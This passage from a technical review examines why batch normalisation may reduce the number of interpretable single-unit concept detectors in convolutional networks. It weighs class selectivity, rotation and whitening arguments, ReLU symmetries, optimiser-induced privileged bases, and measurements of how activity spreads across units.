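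Low selectivity also has a drawback that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), the same two researchers found that less selective networks were more robust to natural image corruptions but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network.

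Selective units may also matter more at the start of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 networks over 90 passes through ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Strongly penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training clearly reduced accuracy. When the penalty began after one to five passes, the networks were almost as accurate as those trained without it.

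Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from this phase. If so, a BN network could be less selective only because it is further past the peak. This explanation is less likely for the CIFAR-10 comparison, because those networks had already reached almost perfect training accuracy.

### Does selectivity measure interpretability?

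The CIFAR-10 experiment would be strong independent support for the AlexNet result if class selectivity were the same as interpretability. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a blog post about the DeepMind study, Morcos and Barrett (2018) use "cat neurons", which respond only to cats, as their example of easily interpretable units. A Meta AI (2020) post on the work of Leavitt and Morcos likewise describes class-selective units as easy to understand in human terms. The DeepMind paper is more careful, noting that the researchers did not measure selectivity for features other than classes, so their conclusions may not apply to those features.

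In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found a unit that detects wheels. Ablating it did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. The unit is easy to interpret but helps the network recognise several classes, so we should not expect it to have a perfect class selectivity score.

The number of classes in the dataset also affects the index. A unit that responded equally to 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and to nothing else would have a selectivity of 0.91. The animal unit in the CIFAR-10 example has a selectivity of only 0.29, although its concept is just as clear. Low selectivity is therefore especially weak evidence that a unit is hard to interpret when the dataset has few classes, as in the one experiment that measured the index with and without BN.

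Bau and colleagues found that the units in their VGG-16 that best matched human concepts were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched less well. This is evidence against equating class selectivity with interpretability. If it holds generally, units that influence more classes could also be more interpretable, and a flat damage curve would be weaker evidence that batch normalisation makes units harder to understand.

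In the AlexNet trained on Places365, however, removing units that matched a concept more closely tended to do more damage to the most affected class, though this link was weaker than the one for class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues also used each measure to predict which of the 365 classes a unit's removal would harm most. A simple classifier was right 38.7% of the time using the unit's concept matches and 38.1% using its selectivity for each class.

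A high selectivity score can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds to ten pictures of cats and nothing else, which has a selectivity of 1 even though it misses almost every cat. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found real units with a similar problem in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One had a selectivity of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, and monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most. Yet those 59 were only about 5% of the monarch photographs, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all.

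Gale and colleagues also compared the selectivity index with human judgement. They generated images that strongly activate a unit and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For about 11 of the 256 conv5 units, at least 80% of participants said yes. The class given by the index never matched the name people gave. For one unit, people answered "dogs" and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the index gave "monitor". In the output layer, where each unit has one class by design, the index matched people's answers about 95% of the time.

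The sample was only 11 units, and the test was strict, since people had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. In the Mechanical Turk study, where people could describe any pattern, most conv5 units counted as interpretable. Even so, the mismatch shows that a hidden unit's preferred class is not a reliable guide to what people see in it.

Gale and colleagues also criticise Network Dissection. They took the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks and plotted their responses to ImageNet photographs. Buses activated the units more on average, but many other images activated them just as strongly. The researchers conclude that these units should not be called "object detectors". If so, a drop in the number of detectors under BN would mean fewer units that partly track a concept, not fewer reliable detectors.

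In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue more broadly that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding networks, and that researchers should study patterns across many units instead. On this view, a drop in selectivity under BN makes networks less convenient to study one unit at a time, but not necessarily harder to understand.

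Some ablation results suggest that dismissing selective units goes too far. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that comparing selectivity across layers is misleading. When the researchers ablated units within one layer at a time, a unit's selectivity and mutual information tended to track its importance. Ranadive and colleagues found that removing the most selective units from their trained ResNet-50s did more damage than removing random ones in the last group of layers, but less in earlier layers.

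Measuring selectivity for concepts instead of classes would avoid the problem of the wheel unit. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) proposes such a measure, with a statistical test for whether a unit's preference exceeds chance. The paper reports moderate but significant selectivity for single concepts in some units of TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Running the test on image networks trained with and without BN could show whether units that lose their preference for a class also lose their preference for a concept.

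## The rotation explanation and its tests

Bau and colleagues also suggested why BN might lower the number of detectors. They called the suggestion an intuition and did not test it on the BN network. It has three steps:

1. BN "whitens" the activations of each layer, which evens out differences in scale.
2. With whitened activations, a network can "easily rotate axes" of its intermediate layers during training.
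3. Rotation mixes the units, so single units stop matching human concepts.

At each position in its maps, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, which specify a point in a space with one axis per unit. The rotation is of this space, not of the image. It replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units and leaves the distances between points unchanged. With two units, a and b, a 45-degree rotation gives the new units (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If a responds to beds and b to lamps, the first new unit responds to both, so its mask fits neither concept well. Later layers can still recover a and b from the new pair, so the rotation loses no information.

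### Rotating the units of a trained network

Earlier research had found that random mixtures of units seemed just as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were generally true, rotating a layer would change which concepts its units match but not how many. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They picked a rotation at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space, applied it to the layer's activations, and ran Network Dissection on the resulting mixtures. The mixtures had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units.

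A random rotation of this size mixes the units thoroughly. The squares of the 256 weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and no single unit dominates. When the researchers rotated the axes only part of the way towards Q, the number of detectors fell gradually as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and it fell more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to begin with.

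Some mixtures still looked meaningful at first glance. For the concept "head", the images that most activated the best mixture seemed highly consistent, but the mixture had a lower IoU over the whole dataset than the best single unit. Judging mixtures by their top images alone can therefore overstate how well they match a concept.

Rotation doesn't have to reduce accuracy, because a network that first applies Qᵀ, the reverse rotation, recovers the original activations and classifies every image as before. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from rotated features without being given the reverse rotation. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected layers from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Similar accuracy is expected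 because the first retrained layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can absorb the rotation into its weights.

The last step of the explanation is therefore well supported, at least for AlexNet. Rotation can remove most of a layer's detectors with almost no loss of accuracy, which resembles the pattern Bau and colleagues saw with BN. But this doesn't show that BN causes any rotation. Extra dropout in conv5 also lowers the number of detectors, so a low number alone is not evidence that the axes have rotated.

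### Standardisation is not whitening

BN gives every channel unit variance but, unlike full whitening, leaves the correlations between channels in place. Ioffe and Szegedy avoided full whitening because it takes a lot of computation and because a mini-batch often contains fewer examples than a layer has activations, which is too few to estimate all the correlations without further adjustments.

The difference matters because only whitened channels look the same from every angle. Take two channels with variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1.2, or in matrix form

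Σ = [[4, 1.2], [1.2, 1]]

If two channels have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2, their correlation is 1.2 / (2 × 1) = 0.6. BN divides each channel by its standard deviation, which changes the covariance matrix to [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]. A 45-degree rotation then gives one channel a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/2 = 1.6 and the other a variance of (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6)/2 = 0.4.

| Stage | Variances | Correlation |
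|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 4 and 1 | 0.6 |
| After BN | 1 and 1 | 0.6 |
| After BN and a 45-degree rotation | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0 |
| After full whitening | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| After full whitening and any rotation | 1 and 1 | 0 |

More generally, the variance of the standardised data at an angle θ from the first axis is 1 + 0.6 sin 2θ. It equals 1 only along the two channel axes, so BN does single out those axes. With more than two channels, some other directions can also have a variance of 1, but all directions do only if no two channels are correlated.

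The order of the operations matters too. If the 45-degree rotation came before a BN layer, BN would rescale the variances of 1.6 and 0.4 both to 1. This would give two uncorrelated channels with equal variances, which no rotation of the original BN output can produce. BN therefore affects a rotated layer differently from an unrotated one, although the rotated version is still possible because gains of √1.6 and √0.4 would restore the old variances.

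Full whitening is neutral. A matrix W whitens the data if WΣWᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any rotation Q,

(QᵀW)Σ(QᵀW)ᵀ = Qᵀ(WΣWᵀ)Q = QᵀQ = I

so QᵀW whitens the data whenever W does. Concept whitening, a later replacement for BN, uses this freedom to point chosen axes at labelled concepts. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) splits every whitening matrix into three operations: standardising each variable, removing the correlations and applying a rotation of one's choice. BN performs only the standardising.

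A layer can fully whiten its input without scrambling the units. One option is ZCA whitening, which uses W = Σ^(−1/2) and adds no further rotation. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026), a study of electricity grids, proves that ZCA changes the original coordinates less, on average, than any other whitening matrix. In the example, the two ZCA channels have correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 with the original ones. But if earlier weights rotated the incoming channels by Q, the ZCA output would rotate by Q as well, so ZCA has no preferred axes of its own.

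Bau and colleagues put "whitens" in quotation marks, so they may have used the word loosely. BN would come close to whitening a layer's channels if the channels were almost uncorrelated, but Bau and colleagues did not measure the correlations in their BN network.

### Rescaling a channel leaves its score unchanged

Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold by rank, so rescaling a channel cannot by itself make a unit lose its label. To show this, suppose that a unit's activation a becomes ca + d, where c is positive, and that only 0.5% of the old values exceeded the threshold T.

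1. The new value exceeds cT + d exactly when the old value exceeded T, so the new threshold is cT + d.
2. Bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages with weights that add up to 1, so every value S of the enlarged map becomes cS + d.
3. The new enlarged map reaches cT + d exactly where the old one reached T.

The unit's mask therefore stays the same, as do its label and its IoU with every concept. A negative c would change the mask, which would then cover the unit's lowest values instead of its highest.

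At test time, BN computes

y = [γ / √(σ² + ε)] x + [β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)]

for each channel, with no mixing between channels. An engineer can build this calculation into the convolution before it by multiplying the filter's weights by the first bracket and adding the second as a constant. The result is an ordinary AlexNet with no BN layers and exactly the same activations, so it has exactly the same detectors. This is true even if γ is negative. Any loss of detectors must therefore lie in the values that the network learned, which means it arose during training.

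Two details limit the derivation. If Network Dissection uses the maps after negative values are set to zero, multiplying by a positive number still changes nothing, but an offset added before that step can slightly shift the edges of a mask. And if fewer than 0.5% of a unit's values are above zero, its threshold drops to zero and its mask covers all of every image, so it can't outline anything. An offset that makes a unit very rarely active could therefore affect its label.

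Rescaling a unit can change the masks of mixtures that include it. If a becomes ten times larger, its own mask stays the same, but a now dominates (a + b)/√2. The result of a rotation experiment therefore depends on the relative scales of the channels, even though the original score does not.

### What ReLU allows a network to rotate

In most of these networks, the nonlinear function after BN is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero in each channel separately. A network can rotate its channels freely only if later layers can undo the rotation after ReLU.

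Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly when this is possible. They asked for which invertible matrices A there is a matrix B such that

ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x)

for every input x. The only matrices that work reorder the channels, multiply them by positive numbers or do both. Reordering the units doesn't affect the number of detectors, and neither does positive rescaling.

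A single input shows that a 45-degree rotation fails. Without the rotation, ReLU turns (−2, −1) into (0, 0), which any matrix B leaves unchanged. Rotating first turns (−2, −1) into about (−2.12, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71), so no B can make the two outputs match. Even if BN did fully whiten the channels, no B could compensate for the rotation in a ReLU network.

BN gives the network a new freedom to rescale channels, not to rotate them. If the weights before a BN layer make a channel three times larger, BN divides by a standard deviation that is also three times larger, so the output stays the same apart from the tiny effect of ε. Godfrey and colleagues show that adding BN therefore introduces extra rescaling symmetries in each layer.

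They also tested the theory on a five-layer network without BN, trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the channels just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random reorderings and rescalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did. This is consistent with the near-perfect recovery that Zhou and colleagues saw, because they rotated AlexNet's features after ReLU, where the next layer's weights can undo the rotation.

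So the second step of the explanation fails if it means that rotation doesn't change what the network computes. A weaker version could still hold, in which BN helps training to move between different mixtures of units even though each mixture makes the network compute something different. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for the implicit effects of training algorithms.

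A further experiment gives an idea of how much units mix in practice. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another trained from a different random start, this time with BN. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, the combined network lost less than 10% accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. With an unrestricted linear connection, it lost almost no accuracy. Much of the difference between the networks is therefore in the order and scale of their channels, but some is in how they mix information across units. The experiment didn't include matching pairs without BN, so it can't show whether BN increases the mixing.

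### Rotating ResNet and ConvNeXt layers

If ReLU makes the units' axes special, removing it should make single units no easier to interpret than mixtures of units. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the MIT rotation experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU at the end of each residual block, a group of layers whose output is added to its input. The second was a ResNet-50 without this final ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function there.

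| Layer | Activation function at the end of the block | Share of interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Block output, standard ResNet-50 | ReLU | Falls |
| Block output, modified ResNet-50 | None | Stays about the same |
| Block output, ConvNeXt | None | Rises |
| Convolution inside a block, modified ResNet-50 | None | Rises |

The contrast between the two ResNets, both of which use BN, fits the theory. If BN had let training turn the axes of the standard ResNet-50 to a completely random position, another random rotation would only have moved them to a different random position, without lowering the average score. The score did fall, so BN had not fully scrambled that network's units. A partial rotation during training remains possible.

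Standardising each channel separately makes the channel axes special in the network's arithmetic, as the two-channel example shows. In the modified ResNet-50, however, single units were no easier to interpret than mixtures, so an axis can be special in this sense without matching anything a person would recognise.

There are some reasons for caution. The networks without a final activation function had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so the number had less room to fall. The standard ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt were existing pretrained models, while Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves, to 76.1% accuracy, so the two ResNets may also differ in how they were trained. ConvNeXt differs from both in many other ways.

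The rising scores are harder to explain. If no axis is special, rotation should leave the score unchanged, but a rise means that random mixtures of units match concepts better than the units themselves do. An appendix on the inner layers of both ResNets describes the same rise there as surprising, though the main text mentions it only for the modified network. The theory does little to explain the rise, because the main symmetry result does not apply inside a residual block.

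Unequal channel scales could be part of the explanation. If a few channels have much larger values than the others, they dominate most mixtures, and many mixtures may then match the same few concepts. The share of interpretable units would rise without the number of distinct concepts increasing. Standardising the channels before the rotation and counting unique detectors afterwards would test this.

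### Activation functions and optimisers that favour the units' axes

Recent experiments show more directly that activation functions can pull a network's features towards particular directions during training. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In one, the compressed layer had 24 units, but the activation function worked along 48 directions that mostly did not coincide with the units' axes. Bird then swept a narrow cone around the layer's activation space and counted how many activations fell inside it at each angle. After training, the activations clustered around directions set by the function and showed no sign of alignment with the units' axes.

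In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared two versions of tanh, a function that squeezes large values towards 1 or −1. The usual version acts on each unit separately. The other shortens the whole list of activations without changing its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This version has no preferred axes. Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind on small photographs and counted the activations close to the planes spanned by pairs of unit axes. With the usual tanh, the count rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000. With the other version, it stayed at about 2,000.

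Bird measured a layer that comes before any activation function, so the alignment must have developed through training. Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them, produced a similar contrast. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) extends the idea by treating the individual neuron as an artefact of the activation functions engineers choose.

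These autoencoders are tiny, and the main evidence is visual. The experiments support the view that functions such as ReLU tie features to units, but Bird left out normalisation to isolate the activation function, so they can't show whether BN strengthens or weakens that tie. Bird lists normalisation layers and optimisers among other possible sources of preferred axes.

Optimisers differ in whether their path depends on the choice of axes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that if the whole problem is rotated, SGD follows the same path, rotated by the same amount. Adam, a popular alternative, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, using a running average of that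 weight's squared gradients. Squaring the gradients before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after it, so Adam's path depends on the axes.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorts nine optimisers by whether rotating the axes affects them. Rotation does not affect Muon, Shampoo or SGD, with or without momentum, which adds a share of past steps to each new one. It does affect Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor. Adam is unaffected only by reordering the axes and flipping their signs. Singh also trained pairs of transformers, the networks behind language models, from starting weights that differed by a rotation but computed the same function. With Adam, the two networks diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56% apart. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How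 do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even small rotations of the data can turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent into a disadvantage.

A transformer language model passes information between its layers through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. In theory, none of the stream's axes should have a special role, but in practice the values along some of them are extreme. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) first suspected LayerNorm, a normalisation layer that depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that works the same however the axes are rotated, but the extreme values remained. They also ruled out rounding errors, which left the optimiser Adam as the most likely cause.

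Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, and measured excess kurtosis, which is about 0 when no axis stands out in this way. It exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. Adam therefore created the special axes in this model, although it also reached the same loss in about a sixteenth as many steps as SGD.

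Researchers usually trained AlexNet with SGD and momentum. If Bau and colleagues did the same, their optimiser gave the units' axes no special role, and any alignment had to come from operations in the network such as ReLU. Repeating the experiment with Adam would add another source of alignment and might change the result. The transformer work again shows that special axes need not be meaningful, because extreme values show that an axis stands out but not what it represents.

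### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have tested whether BN rotates concepts away from single units. A test would need several networks with BN and several without, all trained with the same optimiser and compared at similar accuracy.

If BN only rotates concepts, reversing the rotation should bring the lost detectors back. Researchers could search for the rotation of a BN network's units that gives the most unique detectors, then check the result on held-out images. They would have to run the same search on the networks without BN, since it might raise the number of unique detectors in any network. Closing the gap between the two kinds of network would support the rotation explanation, but if the BN networks still had fewer detectors, rotation alone could not explain the loss.

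The layer itself could also be varied to separate standardisation from whitening:

| Layer before ReLU | Singles out the units' axes | Removes correlations |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | No | No |
| One shared scale for all channels | No | No |
| BN | Yes | No |
| ZCA whitening | No | Yes |

Every version would need to share the learned gain across channels, because separate gains would single out the axes again. If the 2017 explanation is right, ZCA whitening should lower the number of detectors at least as much as BN does. If BN lowered it and ZCA did not, the cause would more likely be the separate standardisation of each channel.

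Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with fixed random rotations built in, and a similar design could separate BN's axes from ReLU's. The network would rotate the channels before BN and rotate them back before ReLU, so that BN standardised mixtures of units while ReLU still acted on individual units. If the number of detectors recovered, that would show that BN's effect depends on BN acting on the same axes as ReLU.

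Watching the units during training would also help. Zhou and colleagues did this for the AlexNet without BN and found that one unit detected snowy mountains by step 2,446, while two others detected roads before switching to cars and airplanes. Saved copies of a BN network would show whether its units change concepts more often. Researchers could also calculate the rotation that best maps each copy's activations onto the next copy's. If BN makes rotation easier, these rotations should mix the units more than in networks without BN.

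## Measurements of how batch normalisation spreads activity across units

Another possible explanation for the lower detector count is that BN spreads information across more units, without rotating the representation. BN gives every channel the same spread before applying the learned gain and offset, so no channel can dominate the others or become negligible. If the network then uses more of its units, several may share the information about a concept such as beds or lamps, and each may match that concept less well. Rescaling alone does not change Network Dissection's labels, so this effect would also have to arise during training, through changes in which units the network relies on.

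### Why channels become unequal

*Proxy-Normalizing Activations to Match Batch Normalization while Removing Batch Dependence* (Labatie, Masters and colleagues, 2021) compares channels by their power, the average of their squared values. Deep in a network without normalisation, power tends to become unequal across channels. In the extreme case, one channel has so much more power than the rest that later layers respond to it alone, as if the layer had only one unit. With BN, every channel has a power of 1 before the gain and offset. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) reports that activations and gradients in deep networks without BN tend to be heavy-tailed, with a few values far larger than the others.

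Layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels of one image together, does not give the same protection. Labatie and colleagues show that in wide networks with random weights, channels drift towards constant values as depth increases. Each layer multiplies the share of power that still varies by at most γ²/(γ² + β²), where γ and β are the typical sizes of the gains and offsets. If these are 1 and 0.2, at most about 15% of the power still varies by layer 50. The researchers saw the same drift in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with layer normalisation, which reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for BN.

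BN also helps units with small weights to grow, as *A Riemannian Mean Field Formulation for Two-layer Neural Networks with Batch Normalization* (2021) describes. Because BN cancels any rescaling of a filter's weights, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and inversely proportional to their length. For example, if a unit's weights and gradient both have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step of gradient descent barely changes the weights' length. A unit whose weights have the same direction but a length of 0.01 has a gradient of length 100, so it takes a step of length 1, and its weights grow to a length of about 1.

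Noise may add to the effect, because the mean and variance differ slightly between mini-batches and so BN randomly disturbs each image's activations during training. *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty ζγ² to the loss. The factor ζ is larger for units with larger outputs, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Noise in the variance also penalises correlations between units.

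The penalty is inversely proportional to the batch size, so it is eight times weaker with 256 images per batch than with 32. Luo and colleagues derived it for a single layer whose units are independent. Their experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 confirmed that gains grow with batch size, but did not measure how evenly activity is spread across units.

### What sharing predicts and rotation does not

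More even activity across units does not rule out rotation. If one unit has a variance of 4 and another never changes, a 45-degree rotation gives both a variance of 2, so both look active. But their correlation is −1, so together they still carry only one independent signal.

Rotation can therefore hide silent units but can't add independent directions to a layer's activity. If 80 of 256 units are silent, the layer's activations vary in at most 176 directions, before and after any rotation. If BN keeps those 80 units in use, the number of directions can rise above 176. The noise version of the sharing explanation also predicts that BN's effect will weaken as batches get larger, which the rotation account does not imply.

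### Participation in a network that learns modular addition

The most direct measurement of whether BN keeps more units in use comes from a small network without convolutions. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained the network to add two numbers from 0 to 30 and give the remainder after division by 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. The network has two fully connected hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each. They used 60% of the 961 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

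Such networks show grokking, which means they fit the training examples early but start answering new ones correctly only much later. The task is popular in interpretability research because the algorithm the network learns is known. The network represents each number as angles on a circle, at a few different frequencies, and adds the angles.

To measure how many units carry out this computation, Sager and colleagues take the length aⱼ of the list of weights that connect unit j to the next layer. For a layer of n units, participation is

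participation = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n Σ aⱼ²)

Participation is 1 if all n units have equal lengths and 1/n if only one has a length above zero. Four units with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a participation of 2² / (4 × 2) = 0.5. Multiplying participation by n gives the effective number of units, which is two in this example. A unit counts as nearly unused if its length is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

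The researchers then added a normalisation layer before each ReLU and averaged the results for the first hidden layer over five runs.

| Normalisation | Participation | Nearly unused units, out of 256 | Participation weighted by activity | Participation measured by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 81 | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| BN | 0.808 | 42 | 0.735 | 0.698 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.356 | 164 | 0.336 | 0.307 |

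Batch normalisation raised the effective number of units from about 156 to 207. All three versions answered at least 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the difference.

The last two columns report measures that avoid a weakness of the basic one. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights halves aⱼ without changing the network's output. Weighting each length by the unit's average activity fixes this, as does measuring how much the correct answer's score changes when the unit is removed. The gap between BN and no normalisation is wider on both measures than on the basic one.

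The BN network was also more robust to losing units. Its accuracy averaged 80.5% over random deletions of up to 80% of the units, compared with 66.9% without normalisation. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 ablation results of Morcos and colleagues, who also found lower class selectivity under BN.

Every training step used all the training pairs, so the batch statistics involved no random sampling and noise can't explain these results. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, is a more likely cause. Sager and colleagues found that a unit stays in use only if its gradient is large compared with this pull. In the network without normalisation, matching each unit's decay to its gradient raised participation to 0.993, whereas making the gradients equal but keeping each unit's original ratio of gradient to decay left it at 0.574. BN probably helps because it makes a unit's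 gradient grow as its incoming weights shrink, which counteracts the decay.

### The role of the gain

BN's learned gain seems to counteract the spreading of activity across units. Without the learned gain and offset, BN gave a participation of 0.996, or about 255 effective units out of 256. Weight decay also applies to the gain. If the gain shrinks towards zero, the unit's signal fades even though BN has just standardised it.

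The trainable gain also explains most of the harm from layer normalisation. Participation fell to 0.094 with layer normalisation after the first hidden layer only. A trainable gain and offset without normalisation gave almost the same value, 0.099. Layer normalisation without a trainable gain gave between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the value for the network with no normalisation. Labatie and colleagues likewise trace the drift towards constant channels to the learned gain and offset rather than to the activation function alone, although they measure a different kind of failure.

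A decaying gain can make convolutional filters inactive too. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained networks with seven convolutional layers, all with BN and ReLU. They counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its gain was below 0.001, and confirmed that removing such filters didn't affect test error.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Inactive filters | Test error |
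|---|---|---|
| Adam, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% |
| Adam, no penalty | 0% | 11.0% |
| SGD, L2 penalty of 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% |
| SGD, L2 penalty of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% |

The L2 penalty discourages large weights and gains by adding a term to each gradient that pulls them towards zero. Mehta and colleagues suggest that filters that respond to few images rarely receive a gradient from the classification task, while the penalty acts on them at every step. Fewer filters were inactive on harder tasks. With Adam and the same penalty, the share of inactive filters fell to 47% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the effect disappeared on ImageNet.

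So BN does not guarantee that every unit stays in use. However, Mehta and colleagues did not train matching networks without BN, which might have lost more filters or fewer. It is worth checking the 2017 AlexNet for inactive filters because they can't detect anything. If many of the BN network's gains were close to zero, inactive filters would explain its lower detector count without rotation or sharing. Such a large loss seems unlikely if Bau and colleagues trained with SGD, especially on a task with so many classes.

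### How far the participation result carries over

The modular addition network has little in common with an image classifier, and its imbalance depends on how it is trained. Sager and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Its participation was already 0.992 without any intervention, so BN could hardly have raised it. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the units in the fully connected layers were nearly unused after training with Adam and an L2 penalty. Only 0.9% were nearly unused with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

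None of these networks is convolutional. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it has many more chances to become active and receive a gradient than a fully connected unit. An AlexNet without BN may therefore have had few nearly unused units. Morcos and colleagues did find dead units in their convolutional networks without BN, but no one has yet measured participation in matched convolutional networks with and without BN.

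### Sparsity and clustering in convolutional networks

In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel trained two convolutional networks, each with and without BN. One had four convolutional layers and was trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). The other was a VGG-16, with 13 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each version from four random starts until it classified almost all its training images correctly. On new MNIST images, accuracy rounded to 99.2% both with and without BN. On new CIFAR-10 images, it was 86.0% with BN and 79.4% without.

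Sparsity here is the share of activations that are exactly zero after ReLU, measured on 5,000 training images. In the digit network, BN made activity less sparse in every layer except the last. But in VGG-16 it made activity more sparse overall, partly because sparsity without BN dropped sharply in the final layers.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the sharing explanation, in which BN makes every unit active more often. BN does not determine how often a unit is active. With a positive gain γ and an offset β, a unit is active after ReLU when its standardised value exceeds −β/γ. If the standardised values follow a bell curve and the gain is 1, an offset of 0 makes the unit active half the time and an offset of −1 makes it active about 16% of the time. Training can produce either offset, so equal scales are compatible with both results.

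Within a layer, channels had similar levels of sparsity to one another, both with and without BN. This suggests that the networks without BN had no large group of silent channels, but the published averages may not reveal one. Each average combines channels with the same number from four separately trained networks, and those channels have no particular relation to one another.

To study clustering, Potgieter and colleagues averaged each activation map to one number and compared 15,000 training images. They used the Davies-Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are compact and far apart. The index divides the sum of each pair of clusters' average widths by the distance between their centres, then averages the highest ratio for each cluster. Two clusters, each with an average width of 1, score (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 when their centres are 4 apart and 0.25 when they are 8 apart.

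When the images were grouped by class, BN gave purer clusters in every layer of both architectures except layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16. When an algorithm grouped the images without using their labels, BN still did better in most VGG-16 layers, but slightly worse in the digit network until the last layer.

Purer clusters are consistent with Morcos and colleagues' finding that units carry more information about the class under BN, but they give no evidence about single units. Rotation preserves distances, so the index would be the same whether each class had its own unit or every unit mixed all ten classes.

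### Derivatives that batch normalisation blocks

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Normalization Is Blind to the First and Second Derivatives*, found a case in which BN makes classes less clustered. Their argument is easiest to follow for one channel with n values in a batch. Near a fixed point c, the loss for a standardised value y is approximately

L(y) ≈ L₀ + g(y − c) + ½h(y − c)²

where g and h are the first and second derivatives of the loss at c. Suppose that every image in the batch has the same g and h.

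1. BN makes the n values add up to 0, so the terms with g add up to −ngc.
2. BN makes the squares of the values add up to n (ignoring ε), so the terms with h add up to ½hn(1 + c²).

Both totals stay the same however the earlier layers change, so neither g nor h can guide the training of those layers. Gradients from higher-order terms still pass back through BN. In a test with artificial loss functions, removing the first- or second-order term changed the gradient before BN by less than a millionth, while removing the third-order term changed it by about half. With several channels, part of the gradient from terms that combine two channels also passes back through BN.

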